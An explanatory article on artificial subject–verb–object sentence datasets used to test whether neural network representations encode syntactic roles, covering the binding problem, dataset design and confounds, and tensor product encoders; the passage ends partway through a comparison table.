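# Subject–verb–object sentence datasets for testing whether neural representations encode syntactic roles

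## Why subject and object are hard to store in a vector

A subject–verb–object (SVO) dataset is a large set of short artificial sentences that all follow one pattern, such as "the doctor will see the lawyer". Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, use these datasets to test how networks represent grammar. A network computes with vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so any information it keeps about a sentence must be stored in those numbers. Because the experimenters composed the sentences, they know the subject, verb and object of each one and can check any method for reading the vectors against them. Much of the recent evidence comes from two August 2026 papers co-written by the Yale linguist R. Thomas McCoy, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) and *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial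 Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026).

### The binding problem

"The doctor will see the lawyer" and "the lawyer will see the doctor" contain the same words but mean different things. A vector that encodes only which words are present is identical for both sentences.

The vector that a network holds for a piece of text at some stage of its processing is a representation. A good deal of interpretability research assumes that a representation is a sum, with one vector for each concept in the text. This is one version of the linear representation hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "dogs jump". If the vector for *dogs* is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for *jump* is [0.6, 1.8], the sentence gets [2.6, 1.5]. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the addition works in the same way. Write e(x) for the vector of the word x, and the two sentences about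 the doctor come out as

e(doctor) + e(see) + e(lawyer) = e(lawyer) + e(see) + e(doctor).

Addition ignores order, so both sentences receive the same code. Weighting each vector by how strongly its concept is present, as some versions of the hypothesis do, does not help because *doctor* and *lawyer* are fully present in both sentences. The same problem arises wherever arrangement matters, as with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "I breathe when I sleep" and "I sleep when I breathe".

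The sum leaves out binding, the combination of each word with the slot it fills. How a network can bind words to slots inside a vector is the binding problem, which cognitive scientists first encountered as a question about the brain. If an observer sees a red square and a green circle, and the brain registers *red*, *green*, *square* and *circle* all at once, it must also keep track of which colour goes with which shape. In 1986, Christoph von der Malsburg called the confusion that results when this fails the "superposition catastrophe". Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber applied the idea to machine learning in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). They argued that a failure of binding was the underlying reason neural networks did not develop symbolic processing on their own, and they partly blamed the way a network's architecture and weights fix the routes information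 takes once training ends.

The 2026 papers instead start from evidence that large language models keep subjects and objects apart. When McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, it correctly turned active sentences into passive ones 94% of the time, and many of those sentences contained adjectives and relative clauses. Such a model must therefore contain some solution to the binding problem, but what form it takes is an open question.

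One crude but workable scheme gives every combination of word and slot its own vector, so that *doctor-as-subject* and *doctor-as-object* are two separate concepts. Sums of these vectors distinguish the two sentences. But a model would need an independent vector for every word in every slot it can fill, a number that Zhang and McCoy think "hopelessly large" for natural language. The vectors also wouldn't show that *doctor-as-subject* and *doctor-as-object* involve the same doctor. The alternative scheme uses a general rule to build the code for each pair from one vector for the word and one for the slot. The argument from scale concerns a model's whole vocabulary, and it can't settle which scheme a model uses for the datasets themselves, because any large model could memorise a few dozen nouns in two slots.

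### Which vector to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and computes one vector per token at each layer, not a single vector for the whole sentence. "Dogs jump." typically yields three vectors per layer. To study how one vector encodes both subject and object, researchers must therefore first find a vector that could contain information about both.

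Sentence-embedding models make this easy, because they are designed to turn a whole text into one vector that a search engine can compare with others. Zhang and McCoy used the output of three of them (ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B). For ordinary language models, they took the vector at the full stop, or period, in the final layer. McCoy and colleagues also used this "period vector", reading it at five depths in each of seven models.

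One reason to use the vector at the full stop is architectural. In these models, the vector at a token can draw on that token and earlier ones, but not later ones. The vector at *doctor* in "the doctor will see the lawyer" therefore cannot contain information about the lawyer. The vector at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. So can the vector at *lawyer*, but it also has to represent the word *lawyer* itself, and at that point the sentence might still continue.

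There is also some evidence that models gather information at punctuation. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2025) merged a single token's vectors from all layers of a model into one vector, then trained a copy of the model to regenerate the preceding text from it. On Wikipedia passages, reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners (words like *the*) and worst from nouns, in every model family examined. Because the method pools all the layers, it doesn't show whether the same is true of the final layer alone. A determiner's vector also can't reflect an object that comes later in the sentence, so the full stop is the better choice for whole sentences.

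McCoy and colleagues then tested the assumption directly on SVO sentences. For each model and depth, they trained a small separate network to reconstruct the preceding sentence from a period vector. The networks reconstructed every sentence correctly for all seven models at all five depths. Since any noun in the set could be subject or object, perfect scores were possible only if the period vector distinguished "the captain helped the baker" from "the baker helped the captain". On longer sentences of varying structure, the networks typically reconstructed more than half of the sentences without a single wrong word.

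This establishes that the information is there, but the evidence that the language model itself uses it at the full stop is weaker. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. They then set the vectors at full stops and question marks to zero to test whether the model needed them, and set all the other vectors to zero to test whether the punctuation vectors were enough. The punctuation vectors were both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of DeepSeek's twenty-four, and none of Gemma's. Even in GPT-2, much of the effect came from the question mark. The full stops alone were necessary in the first five layers but not sufficient there.

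A second test supported the same conclusion. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at a prompt's first period with the one from a different prompt, and checked whether the answer now followed the imported sentence. In DeepSeek it did so about 60% of the time at one early layer and about 20% of the time elsewhere. In Gemma the swap had little effect. A larger Gemma model was among the seven whose period vectors yielded perfect reconstructions of SVO sentences. The model versions and tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can store a complete sentence at the period and still rely mostly on other tokens. The period vector is therefore more useful for studying how a model can store a sentence than for finding out what information the model later uses.

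### Subject, agent and second word

In "the doctor will help the lawyer", *doctor* has a syntactic role, a thematic role and a linear position. A syntactic role is a word's grammatical function, here subject, verb or object, and *doctor* is the subject. A thematic role is a participant's part in the event. The doctor is the agent, the one who acts, and the lawyer is the patient, the one acted upon. Linear position is a word's place in the order, counted from the left or the right, and *doctor* is second from the left. In a passive sentence about the same event, the doctor is still the agent but is no longer the subject.

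| Sentence | Word | Syntactic role | Thematic role | Position from left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the doctor will help the lawyer | doctor | subject | agent | 2nd |
| | lawyer | object | patient | 6th |
| the lawyer will be helped by the doctor | lawyer | subject | patient | 2nd |
| | doctor | part of the *by*-phrase | agent | 8th |

The doctor is the agent in both "the doctor will help the lawyer" and "the lawyer will be helped by the doctor", but is the subject only in the first. Passives therefore separate syntactic role from thematic role. They don't separate being the subject from appearing early, because the subject is the second word in both sentences. Separating those requires extra material, as in "tomorrow the doctor will help the lawyer", where the doctor is still the subject and agent but is now the third word.

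In a dataset of only plain active sentences, the subject, the agent and the second word are always the same word. A method that seems to find the subject might just as well be finding the agent or the second word. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own SVO sentences, in which the subject is always second from the left and fourth from the right. They rely on their more varied sentences to separate grammar from word order.

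*Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes two sentence representations similar in four language models. People judge the similarity of two sentences largely by whether they share the same agent (who acts) and the same patient (who is acted upon). In the models, similarity reflected the sentences' syntax rather than who was agent and who was patient. The researchers also found little evidence of these roles in any subset of a representation's units. They did find information about these roles, independent of syntax, in some attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another.

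A small decoder can recover every SVO sentence from a period vector even though the vector encodes thematic roles only faintly. The decoder only has to recover the words in order, and in an active sentence with a fixed pattern, word order determines the roles. It could therefore score perfectly on a vector that encoded the words and their order but nothing about agents.

### Labels and measures

Unlike natural text, the datasets come with correct answers in the form of concept labels, each pairing a syntactic role with a word. For example, "The doctor will see the lawyer" has the labels subject–doctor, verb–see and object–lawyer. Researchers score several kinds of tool against these labels.

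A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a representation. It scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the vector's entries plus a constant, then picks the answer with the highest score. For the sentence above, a working subject probe returns *doctor*. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will respond to a single recognisable concept. They have to guess what a feature stands for when they use ordinary text, but with SVO sentences they can check whether it becomes active when, for example, "doctor" is the subject.

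For methods that rebuild a vector, the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in a set of vectors that the reconstruction captures. Zhang and McCoy compute it as

R² = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²,

where x is an original vector, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average of all the vectors in the evaluation set. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Offering the average vector every time scores 0. Because the measure is relative to how much the vectors vary, it allows comparison between models of very different sizes.

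R² also weights all variation equally, whether or not the network uses it. Zhang and McCoy approximated the internal vector of a small recurrent network that reverses strings of digits. Their approximation had an R² of only 0.83, but when they substituted it for the original vector, the network still reversed every test string correctly, so the missing 17% of the variation made no difference to that task. In principle, a reconstruction could also capture most of the variation but lose the small part that identifies the subject.

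### Why the sentences are artificial

Researchers write datasets such as 29,000 sentences about doctors, lawyers and linguists seeing one another because natural text makes it hard to separate what a representation contains from the form in which it is stored. When a method fails to find the subject in a paragraph of news, the network may not have stored it, the network may have stored it in a form the method cannot read, or other content may have taken up most of the vector. With SVO sentences, the experimenter has good grounds for saying what the content is, because the words *the* and *will* never change and the sentences differ only in subject, verb and object. Zhang and McCoy give this as their reason for using controlled material, as do McCoy and colleagues. It lets them study the form of storage without first having to discover features without supervision, which is difficult.

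The control depends on choosing nouns that could each plausibly be the subject. In "the chef will cook the soup", a decoder could identify the subject from a bag of words, without any information about roles, because soup cannot cook. This is why the datasets use long lists of occupations. A doctor and a lawyer can each see the other, so the meanings of the words do not reveal which one is the subject.

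## How the sentence sets are built

Zhang and McCoy generated all of their sentences from one template:

the [subject] will [verb] the [object].

This dataset fills both noun slots from a single list of 77 singular nouns. Nearly all are occupations, such as *accountant* and *violinist*, though there are a few exceptions, such as *tourist*. The verbs are *see*, *help*, *visit*, *teach* and *call*. The dataset includes every combination, such as "the umpire will help the librarian", which gives 77 × 5 × 77 = 29,645 sentences from only 82 content words.

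### The choices behind the template

The most important choice is to draw subjects and objects from the same list of nouns, so that the set includes both "the doctor will see the lawyer" and "the lawyer will see the doctor." If they came from separate lists, the sentences would be useless for studying binding, because *doctor* would always be a subject and the word alone would reveal its role.

*Teach* is the verb in every sentence that contains it, so recovering the verb shows only that the word is present. High scores on verbs therefore don't show how a vector binds words to roles.

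Zhang and McCoy picked these five verbs because an occupation noun makes sense as the subject or the object of any of them. A verb like *arrest* would have been a worse choice, since a detective is a much more likely subject than a violinist. Even with the chosen verbs, some sentences are more ordinary than others. For example, "the professor will teach the student" is more ordinary than "the student will teach the professor". This doesn't help an analysis trained on the set, because each of the 77 nouns is the subject of *teach* in exactly 77 sentences. But a language model has learned from text in which professors do most of the teaching, so its vector for the second sentence might reflect how unusual that sentence is, which none of the labels describe.

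Zhang and McCoy give the model that approximates the network's vectors only three pairs per sentence, such as (actor, subject), (see, verb) and (chef, object), leaving out *the*, *will* and the full stop. The model also adds one fixed vector to every reconstruction, which they expect to account for whatever the constant words contribute. Reproducing that contribution doesn't raise R², because R² uses the average vector as its baseline, and that vector already includes it.

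The fixed words also remove some minor cues. If the sentences used *a* and *an* instead of *the*, the article would carry information about the noun after it ("an actor", "a doctor"). Every noun is singular, so subject–verb agreement can't be used to tell which noun is the subject.

Using a single template keeps the number of words constant, so differences in length can't explain differences between vectors. However, it also ties each role to one position, and the results apply directly only to active statements of this form.

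### Counts and base rates

Each sentence has one of 77 subject labels, one of 5 verb labels and one of 77 object labels, from a total of 159. Each subject or object label, such as subject–doctor, applies to 5 × 77 = 385 sentences, or 1.3% of the set. Each verb label applies to 77 × 77 = 5,929 sentences, or 20%.

At these base rates, random guessing would get the verb right in one sentence out of five but the subject right in only one out of 77. Accuracy is nearly meaningless for a single label, because a detector for subject–doctor that never fired would be correct 98.7% of the time. This is a good reason to score a detector by how well it ranks sentences that contain the label above those that don't, as Zhang and McCoy do for their sparse autoencoders.

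For claims about binding, random guessing is the wrong comparison anyway. Suppose a vector stored the words of a sentence and nothing about their roles. A method reading it would know that the two nouns were *doctor* and *lawyer*, and could pick one of them as the subject by tossing a coin. It would be right in half of the 29,260 sentences with two different nouns, and in all 385 sentences where both nouns are the same. This comes to

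(29,260 / 2 + 385) / 29,645 = 50.6%.

A probe that identifies the subject correctly 50% of the time does far better than the 1.3% expected from random guessing, but only a score well above 50.6% is evidence that the vector distinguishes subject from object.

Little of the variation among the sentences comes from syntactic roles. Identifying one sentence among the 29,645 takes about 15 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Nearly all of them are needed to find out which words are present, and only one is needed to find out which noun is the subject.

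Generating every combination produces the 385 sentences that use one noun twice, such as "the actor will see the actor". They are grammatical but odd, since a speaker would say *himself* or *herself* if they meant one actor and probably "another actor" if they meant two. Swapping the nouns leaves the sentence unchanged, so these sentences can't test whether a vector records noun order. They make up 1.3% of the set, so they do little harm.

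Generating every combination also gives each sentence many counterparts that differ from it by one word. For "the doctor will see the lawyer", 76 other sentences differ only in the subject, 76 only in the object and 4 only in the verb. Researchers can use these counterparts to test whether changing *doctor* to *actor* moves the vector in the same direction regardless of the other words. Zhang and McCoy built 44,468 groups of four sentences for this purpose from the test sentences alone. The subject changes in 22,488 of the groups and the object in 21,980.

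### Training and test sentences

Zhang and McCoy assigned 80% of the sentences to training, 10% to evaluation (for choosing the best version of a trained method) and 10% to the final test. They give the sizes as 23,717, 2,965 and "2.966", evidently a misprint for 2,966. These add up to 29,648, three more than the set contains. A correct split would be 23,716, 2,964 and 2,965, one fewer in each part. One possible cause is that a header line was counted in each of three files. The difference is too small to affect any result.

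The set has no duplicates, so no test sentence appears in the training portion, but the test sentences closely resemble the training sentences. Each subject label has about 308 training sentences, so the method is trained on hundreds of sentences with *doctor* as the subject. Nearly every test sentence also has the same subject and object as at least one training sentence. For example, four other sentences differ from "The doctor will see the lawyer" only in the verb, and the chance that all four are outside the training portion is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Only around five test sentences should therefore contain a subject–object pair that is absent from training.

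A method could pass such a test by learning a separate code for each of the 159 labels. Both 2026 papers address this weakness by withholding certain word–role pairs from training.

The test portion also has only about 38 sentences per subject label, so a single mistake changes that label's score by 2.6 percentage points. The difference between two particular nouns is therefore rarely worth interpreting, but averages over all the nouns are much more stable.

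### The larger set

McCoy and colleagues built their sentences the same way, but on a larger scale. They combined 80 singular occupation nouns with 16 past-tense verbs that can take any of the nouns as subject or object, as in "The spy helped the poet." The split sizes in this dataset add up exactly to the total.

| | Zhang and McCoy | McCoy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Template | the [noun] will [verb] the [noun]. | The [noun] [past-tense verb] the [noun]. |
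| Nouns | 77 | 80 |
| Verbs | 5 | 16 |
| Sentences | 29,645 | 102,400 |
| Possible word–role pairs | 159 | 176 |
| Sentences with a given subject | 385 (1.3%) | 1,280 (1.25%) |
| Sentences with a given verb | 5,929 (20%) | 6,400 (6.25%) |
| Sentences with the same noun twice | 385 | 1,280 |
| Best subject score from words alone | 50.6% | 50.6% |
| Training / evaluation / test | 23,717 / 2,965 / 2,966 (as printed) | 81,920 / 10,240 / 10,240 |

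The extra verbs make the verb harder to guess and provide 128 test sentences for each subject, enough to draw some conclusions about individual nouns. The word order is still fixed, however, and the test sentences are still familiar, because with 16 verbs the subject–object pair in any given test sentence almost certainly appears in training too.

McCoy and colleagues also used two kinds of longer sentence. One joins two simple clauses ("the [noun] [verb] the [noun], and the [noun] [verb] the [noun]"). The other comes from a small grammar that generates passives, relative clauses and embedded clauses out of 80 nouns, 10 adjectives, 16 ordinary verbs and 4 verbs like *believed* that can introduce a clause. They took 200,000 sentences from this grammar for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.

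With 80 nouns and 16 verbs, two simple clauses already allow 80⁴ × 16² sentences, or about 10 billion, which is too many to use in full. Researchers have to take a sample, in which the labels are only roughly balanced. The simple sets have exact base rates because they are small enough to include every combination.

### Earlier designs

Sentence sets written for this purpose go back about a decade. Before that, researchers in distributional semantics, who model a word's meaning through the contexts in which it occurs, often tested sentence vectors on pairs of short transitive sentences. They checked whether the similarity between the two vectors matched people's ratings of how similar the sentences were. Each rating covers whole sentences, so it can't isolate what a vector records about the subject.

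Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, proposed building controlled sets because systems could exploit superficial cues in an existing benchmark, SICK. In SICK, a system has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ettinger et al. cited a finding that 86.4% of the contradictions could be recognised from the presence of a negation alone, so a system could score well on those pairs without working out what either sentence meant.

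They solved this by using the same words in positive and negative examples. To test whether a vector records the professor as the one who recommends, they would contrast "the professor recommended the student" with "the student recommended the professor". They added passives and relative clauses, some of which mislead any method that relies on neighbouring words. In "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", *the school* comes directly before *recommended*, although it is the professor who recommends. The labels are based on thematic roles, so "the administrator was recommended by the professor" is also a positive example.

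In 2016 Ettinger and colleagues tried this only on a small scale. They trained classifiers on 1,000 sentences and tested them on 500, all active or passive, with *school* as either agent or patient. They acknowledged that simple word-order rules might be enough for such sentences, although averaged word vectors, which keep no order, did no better than chance. For another task, detecting whether a sentence mentioned a human, they kept every human noun in the test set out of the training sentences. The 2026 papers apply a similar precaution to pairs of words and roles.

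*Assessing Composition in Sentence Vector Representations* (Ettinger, Elgohary and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that generates large annotated sets of sentences meeting the user's syntactic, semantic and lexical constraints.

Any such program will generate some strange sentences. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik considered this acceptable and possibly useful. People can understand "blue giraffes interrogate the apple" without finding it sensible, so combining words into a meaning doesn't seem to require a plausible result. A strange sentence is also less likely to be in a model's training data, and if it isn't there, the model has to build the meaning from the parts. This defence also works well for the 2026 sets, where a sentence like "the umpire will teach the astronomer" is clear and probably rare.

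In 2016, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik proposed varying the sentences enough that no superficial cue would reliably predict the right answer. Zhang and McCoy removed nearly all variety from their 2026 sets. Those sets are suited to studying how a vector stores three known words, but they can't separate grammatical role from word order.

SVO-Probes is a well-known dataset with a similar name but a different purpose. Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) built it in *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* to test models that match sentences with images. They extracted triplets such as (girl, lie, grass) from image captions, collected matching photographs and asked annotators to write a sentence for each. They then paired each sentence with a second photograph in which only the subject, verb or object differed, such as a puppy lying on the grass or a girl sitting on it. The dataset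 has more than 48,000 image–sentence pairs and covers 421 verbs. The paper's main model judged whether image and sentence matched with 60.8% accuracy when the verb differed, 67.0% when the subject differed and 73.4% when the object differed, where chance is 50%. Part of the gap between subjects and objects may come from word choice, because the substituted subjects were closer in meaning to the originals than the substituted objects were. Later work on image–language models, including *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) and *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025), has continued to use the dataset. SVO-Probes is a weak test of binding because the second image replaces an element and never swaps the subject with the object. A model could reject "a girl lies on the grass" for the puppy photograph by noticing that there is no girl. An image-based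 test of binding would need pairs like a girl chasing a puppy and a puppy chasing a girl.

### Confounds and how to remove them

A confound in these sets is anything besides encoded grammatical roles that could produce a good score. Removing one confound can introduce another. For example, passives separate the subject from the agent, but they also add the word *by*, so a method could find the agent by picking the noun that follows it. Relative clauses make that shortcut less reliable, but the sentences are longer and the vector has more to encode, so a failure is harder to interpret. This is a good reason to run the same method on simple sentences first and then on varied ones, as McCoy and colleagues did.

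| Confound | How a method could score well without finding roles | Design that removes it | Where researchers used or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each role has a fixed position | Report the second word as the subject | Put other material before the subject, such as an opening *when* clause | McCoy and colleagues, varied sentences |
| A word's meaning suggests its role | Choose the likelier subject | One noun list for both slots, and verbs that suit every pairing | Zhang and McCoy; McCoy and colleagues |
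| Test sentences contain only familiar word–role pairs | Learn a separate code for each pair | Withhold some pairs from training and test on them | Zhang and McCoy; McCoy and colleagues |
| All sentences have the same syntax | Find the agent, which is always the subject in active sentences | Add passives, relative clauses and embedded clauses | Ettinger and colleagues (2016); McCoy and colleagues, varied sentences |
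| Positive and negative examples contain different words | Detect the presence of a word | Use the same words in both | Ettinger and colleagues (2016) |
| Some labels are more common than others | Favour the common labels | Include every combination exactly once | Zhang and McCoy; McCoy and colleagues, simple sentences |

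## What a label such as subject–doctor claims about a vector

The label subject–doctor is true of 385 sentences in the smaller dataset, whether or not a network has processed them. Researchers who use the label to score a vector also assume that part of the vector corresponds to the doctor being the subject. There are at least three accounts of what that part could be, and most of the usual tests can't distinguish between two of them.

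### Three accounts of storage

Let h be a network's vector for "the doctor will see the lawyer", and let e(x) be the vector for a single concept x.

| Account | How the vector is built | Relation of subject–doctor to object–doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | h = e(doctor) + e(see) + e(lawyer) | Identical |
| Separate codes | h = e(subject–doctor) + e(verb–see) + e(object–lawyer) | None |
| Systematic binding | h = B(doctor, subject) + B(see, verb) + B(lawyer, object), with one rule B for all pairs | Same word vector, different role vector |

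McCoy and colleagues set out the same three options for the sentence "cats chase dogs".

The words-only and separate-codes accounts are both versions of the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy write it as a sum of concept vectors:

h = Σ cᵢ.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a concept. It gives the words-only account if every word is a concept, and separate codes if every pairing of a word with a role is a concept.

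In other researchers' version of the hypothesis, a concept is a direction in the space of a model's vectors. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, cite earlier work that found such directions for sentiment, toxicity and refusal, but object that a "bag of linear directions" leaves out how things are related. Those findings provide little evidence about subject–doctor, because a text can be positive or toxic as a whole, without anything having to fill a role such as subject.

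Systematic binding fits the formula because it is also a sum of vectors, but it requires the vectors for subject–doctor and object–doctor to come from the same doctor vector. Small decoders recovered every SVO sentence from the period vectors, which rules out the words-only account for those vectors but leaves open whether the vectors for the pairs are related to one another.

### The argument from vocabulary size

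A rough calculation illustrates the objection that language would need too many separate codes. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and each can fill any of 20 syntactic slots, separate codes would require a million vectors, while binding would require 50,020 vectors and a rule for combining them. The number of slots also isn't fixed. For their varied sentences, McCoy and colleagues define a word's syntactic role as the chain of grammatical relations that connects it to the root of the sentence, so each additional level of embedding creates new roles.

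A vector with several thousand dimensions probably has room for a million separate codes, since a space that size has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Learning the codes is harder, because the model would have to learn each pair from sentences that contain it, and nothing it learned about the doctor as an object would help with the doctor as a subject.

This is a good argument against separate codes for rare combinations, but a weaker argument against them for common ones. A model could have separate codes for pairs that occur thousands of times in its training text and use a rule for the rest. McCoy and colleagues allow for such a mixture. In the SVO datasets, encoding words and roles separately reduces the number of vectors only from 159 to 85 (82 words and 3 roles) in the smaller set and from 176 to 99 in the larger.

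### Binding by multiplication

The binding rule in both papers is the tensor product representation (TPR), which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, now one of McCoy's co-authors, introduced in 1987. A TPR describes a structure as a set of fillers, the content elements, in roles, the structural slots. In an SVO sentence, *doctor* is a filler and *subject* is a role. Each filler has a vector f and each role has a vector r. Binding them means multiplying every entry of f by every entry of r and arranging the products in a grid with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r. This grid is the outer product, f ⊗ r. The code for the whole sentence is the sum of the grids for its pairs:

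E = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ.

Recovering a filler from this sum is called unbinding. It requires an unbinding vector u for each role, chosen so that its dot product with its own role vector is 1 and its dot product with every other role vector is 0. For a sentence with the doctor as subject and the lawyer as object (leaving out the verb), multiplying E by the subject's unbinding vector gives

E u_subject = f_doctor (r_subject · u_subject) + f_lawyer (r_object · u_subject) = f_doctor × 1 + f_lawyer × 0 = f_doctor.

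For example, let *doctor* be (1, 0), *lawyer* (0, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1). The unbinding vector for the subject is then (1, −1), because its dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. Likewise, the unbinding vector for the object is (0, 1). In the table, a semicolon separates the two rows of each grid.

| Step | The doctor sees the lawyer | The lawyer sees the doctor |
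|---|---|---|
| Bind the subject | doctor ⊗ subject = [1 0; 0 0] | lawyer ⊗ subject = [0 0; 1 0] |
| Bind the object | lawyer ⊗ object = [0 0; 1 1] | doctor ⊗ object = [1 1; 0 0] |
| Add the two grids | E = [1 0; 1 1] | E = [1 1; 1 0] |
| Multiply by (1, −1) to find the subject | (1, 0), doctor | (0, 1), lawyer |
| Multiply by (0, 1) to find the object | (0, 1), lawyer | (1, 0), doctor |

The two word orders now have different codes, and unbinding each code recovers the right subject. Multiplying by the subject's role vector instead of its unbinding vector would not have worked, because the two role vectors overlap. For "the doctor sees the lawyer", the result would have been (1, 1), which is doctor plus lawyer.

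Exact unbinding is possible when the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. If subject and object had the same role vector r, the sum would be (doctor + lawyer) ⊗ r for both sentences, which is equivalent to the words-only account. McCoy and colleagues use this case, with one role for every word, as their null hypothesis that a vector records no structure. Zhang and McCoy use three role vectors with four entries each, which makes independence very likely.

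### From the TPR to a network's vector

A real network's vector is a single list of numbers whose length its designers chose for other reasons, so it can't be compared with a grid directly. The Tensor Product Encoder (TPE) adds a conversion step:

h = W vec(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

vec turns the grid into one long list of its entries, W is a matrix of weights, and b is a vector that is the same for every sentence. To fit a TPE, researchers leave the network unchanged and adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the output is as close as possible to the network's own vectors. They must decide beforehand which roles the words fill.

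McCoy and colleagues give two reasons for including W. The first is that W lets the grid match the size of the network's vectors. Without W, a grid could match vectors with 127 entries only if the fillers or the roles were single numbers, because 127 is prime. The second is that the same arrangement of points can appear in shuffled, rotated or stretched coordinates, much as heights in feet and metres carry the same information.

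A good fit is evidence about how the vectors are arranged, not about how the network produced them. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that any network computes outer products, and they use word2vec, an early system for making word vectors, to show that vectors can be arranged systematically without a rule that generates them. Researchers reported that word2vec's vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, is close to its vector for *queen*. But word2vec is only a lookup table with one unconstrained vector per word, so if *queen* had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its vector to the right place. Similarly, a language model might have systematically arranged vectors for the pairs it was trained on but no rule for producing vectors for new pairs.

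A good fit also does not identify which binding scheme a network uses. Several alternatives to the TPR, including holographic reduced representations, are special cases of a TPR followed by a linear map, so a TPE could fit a network that used any of them.

W also makes unbinding harder. To find the subject from h, researchers have to subtract b, undo W to recover the grid, and then multiply the grid by the unbinding vector. Often W has no exact inverse. In Zhang and McCoy's experiments with digit sequences, the grid had 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries and the network's vector had 256, so they used a regularised pseudoinverse, an approximate inverse that limits the influence of directions W shrinks almost to nothing. This often worked, though they offer "no principled explanations" for why. They suspect that the grids occupy only part of the available space, and a count supports this. Sequences of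 six tokens, each with 20 possible values, can occupy at most 6 × 20 − 5 = 115 of the 4,096 dimensions, so a vector with 256 entries has enough room to keep them all distinct.

### When a TPE is no stricter than a list of codes

A TPE uses the same filler vector in every pair that contains *doctor*, but whether this makes it more constrained than a list of separate codes depends on the length of the vectors. McCoy and colleagues warn that a TPE can learn an unrelated vector for every pair if the filler vectors have at least as many entries as there are fillers and the role vectors have at least as many entries as there are roles. The sizes that Zhang and McCoy chose for the SVO sentences meet this condition, so their TPE could be as unconstrained as a list of separate codes. This conclusion is an inference from the published sizes, not a result in either paper.

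The dataset has 82 fillers and three roles. The filler vectors have 128 entries for the embedding models and 256 for the language models, and the role vectors have four. Barring a coincidence in training, the 82 filler vectors are linearly independent, and so are the three role vectors. Outer products of independent fillers with independent roles are also independent, so the dataset's 159 filler–role pairs correspond to 159 independent grids in a space of at least 128 × 4 = 512 dimensions.

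A linear map can send independent vectors to any vectors. So for any list of 159 target vectors, some W sends each pair to its target. The shared *doctor* vector imposes no restriction, because W can send doctor ⊗ subject and doctor ⊗ object to completely unrelated vectors. On this dataset, a TPE of this size can therefore represent everything that separate codes can.

It can't represent anything more. W acts on each grid separately, so the output is always a fixed vector plus one contribution from each word:

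h = b + s(doctor) + v(see) + o(lawyer),

where s, v and o are the subject, verb and object effects. Statisticians call this an additive, or main-effects, model.

Researchers wouldn't even need to train a TPE to find the best-fitting effects. Every subject occurs equally often with every verb and every object, so averaging the vectors of all 385 sentences with the doctor as subject cancels out the differences due to verbs and objects. Write m for the average of all the vectors in the set, and m(x) for the average over the sentences with label x. The additive model with the smallest squared error is then

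ĥ = m(subject–doctor) + m(verb–see) + m(object–lawyer) − 2m.

This formula is exact for the complete set. The training portion is a random 80% of the sentences and only nearly balanced, so an exact fit there would need an ordinary regression. No TPE with these three roles can achieve a higher R² on the complete set than this formula, so if a trained TPE scored well below it, the cause would be the TPE's training, not the structure of the network's vectors.

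The R² of a large TPE on these sentences therefore measures how close the vectors are to being sums of a subject part, a verb part and an object part. The TPEs reached at least 0.90 for the embedding models and more than 0.60 for the language models. This is informative because a network could have given each of the 29,645 sentences its own vector, with the contribution of *professor* as subject changing completely between *teach* and *call*. A high R² limits how much the contributions can vary in this way, but it supports separate codes and binding equally.

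Lee and colleagues met a similar problem in OthelloGPT, an eight-layer network trained on 20 million transcripts of the board game Othello. The network represents whether each of the 64 squares is empty, holds a piece of the player to move or holds an opponent's piece. Earlier researchers decoded these states with 64 × 3 = 192 separately learned directions. Lee and colleagues instead trained a single probe based on TPRs, with one vector for each square and one for each of the three states. When the square vectors had 64 entries, one per square, the directions implied by the probe were almost the same as the 192 separate ones. They took this to suggest that the probe had only rewritten those directions in another form.

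Shorter square vectors are more informative, because 64 squares can't all have independent vectors in fewer than 64 dimensions. With 52-entry square vectors, the probe still reached 99% accuracy, using 56,582 parameters compared with 98,304 for separate directions. But adding the same vector to all three of a square's directions doesn't change the answer, so two directions per square are enough. That reduces the 98,304 to 65,536 and the saving to about 14%. The compressed probe still does the same task with fewer parameters, which is some evidence of shared structure. The TPE for the SVO sentences has no such advantage, because its matrix W has at least 512 columns, while a list of separate codes needs only 159 vectors.

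### What each account predicts

| Test | Words only | Separate codes | Systematic binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the subject | At most 50.6% correct | Can be perfect | Can be perfect |
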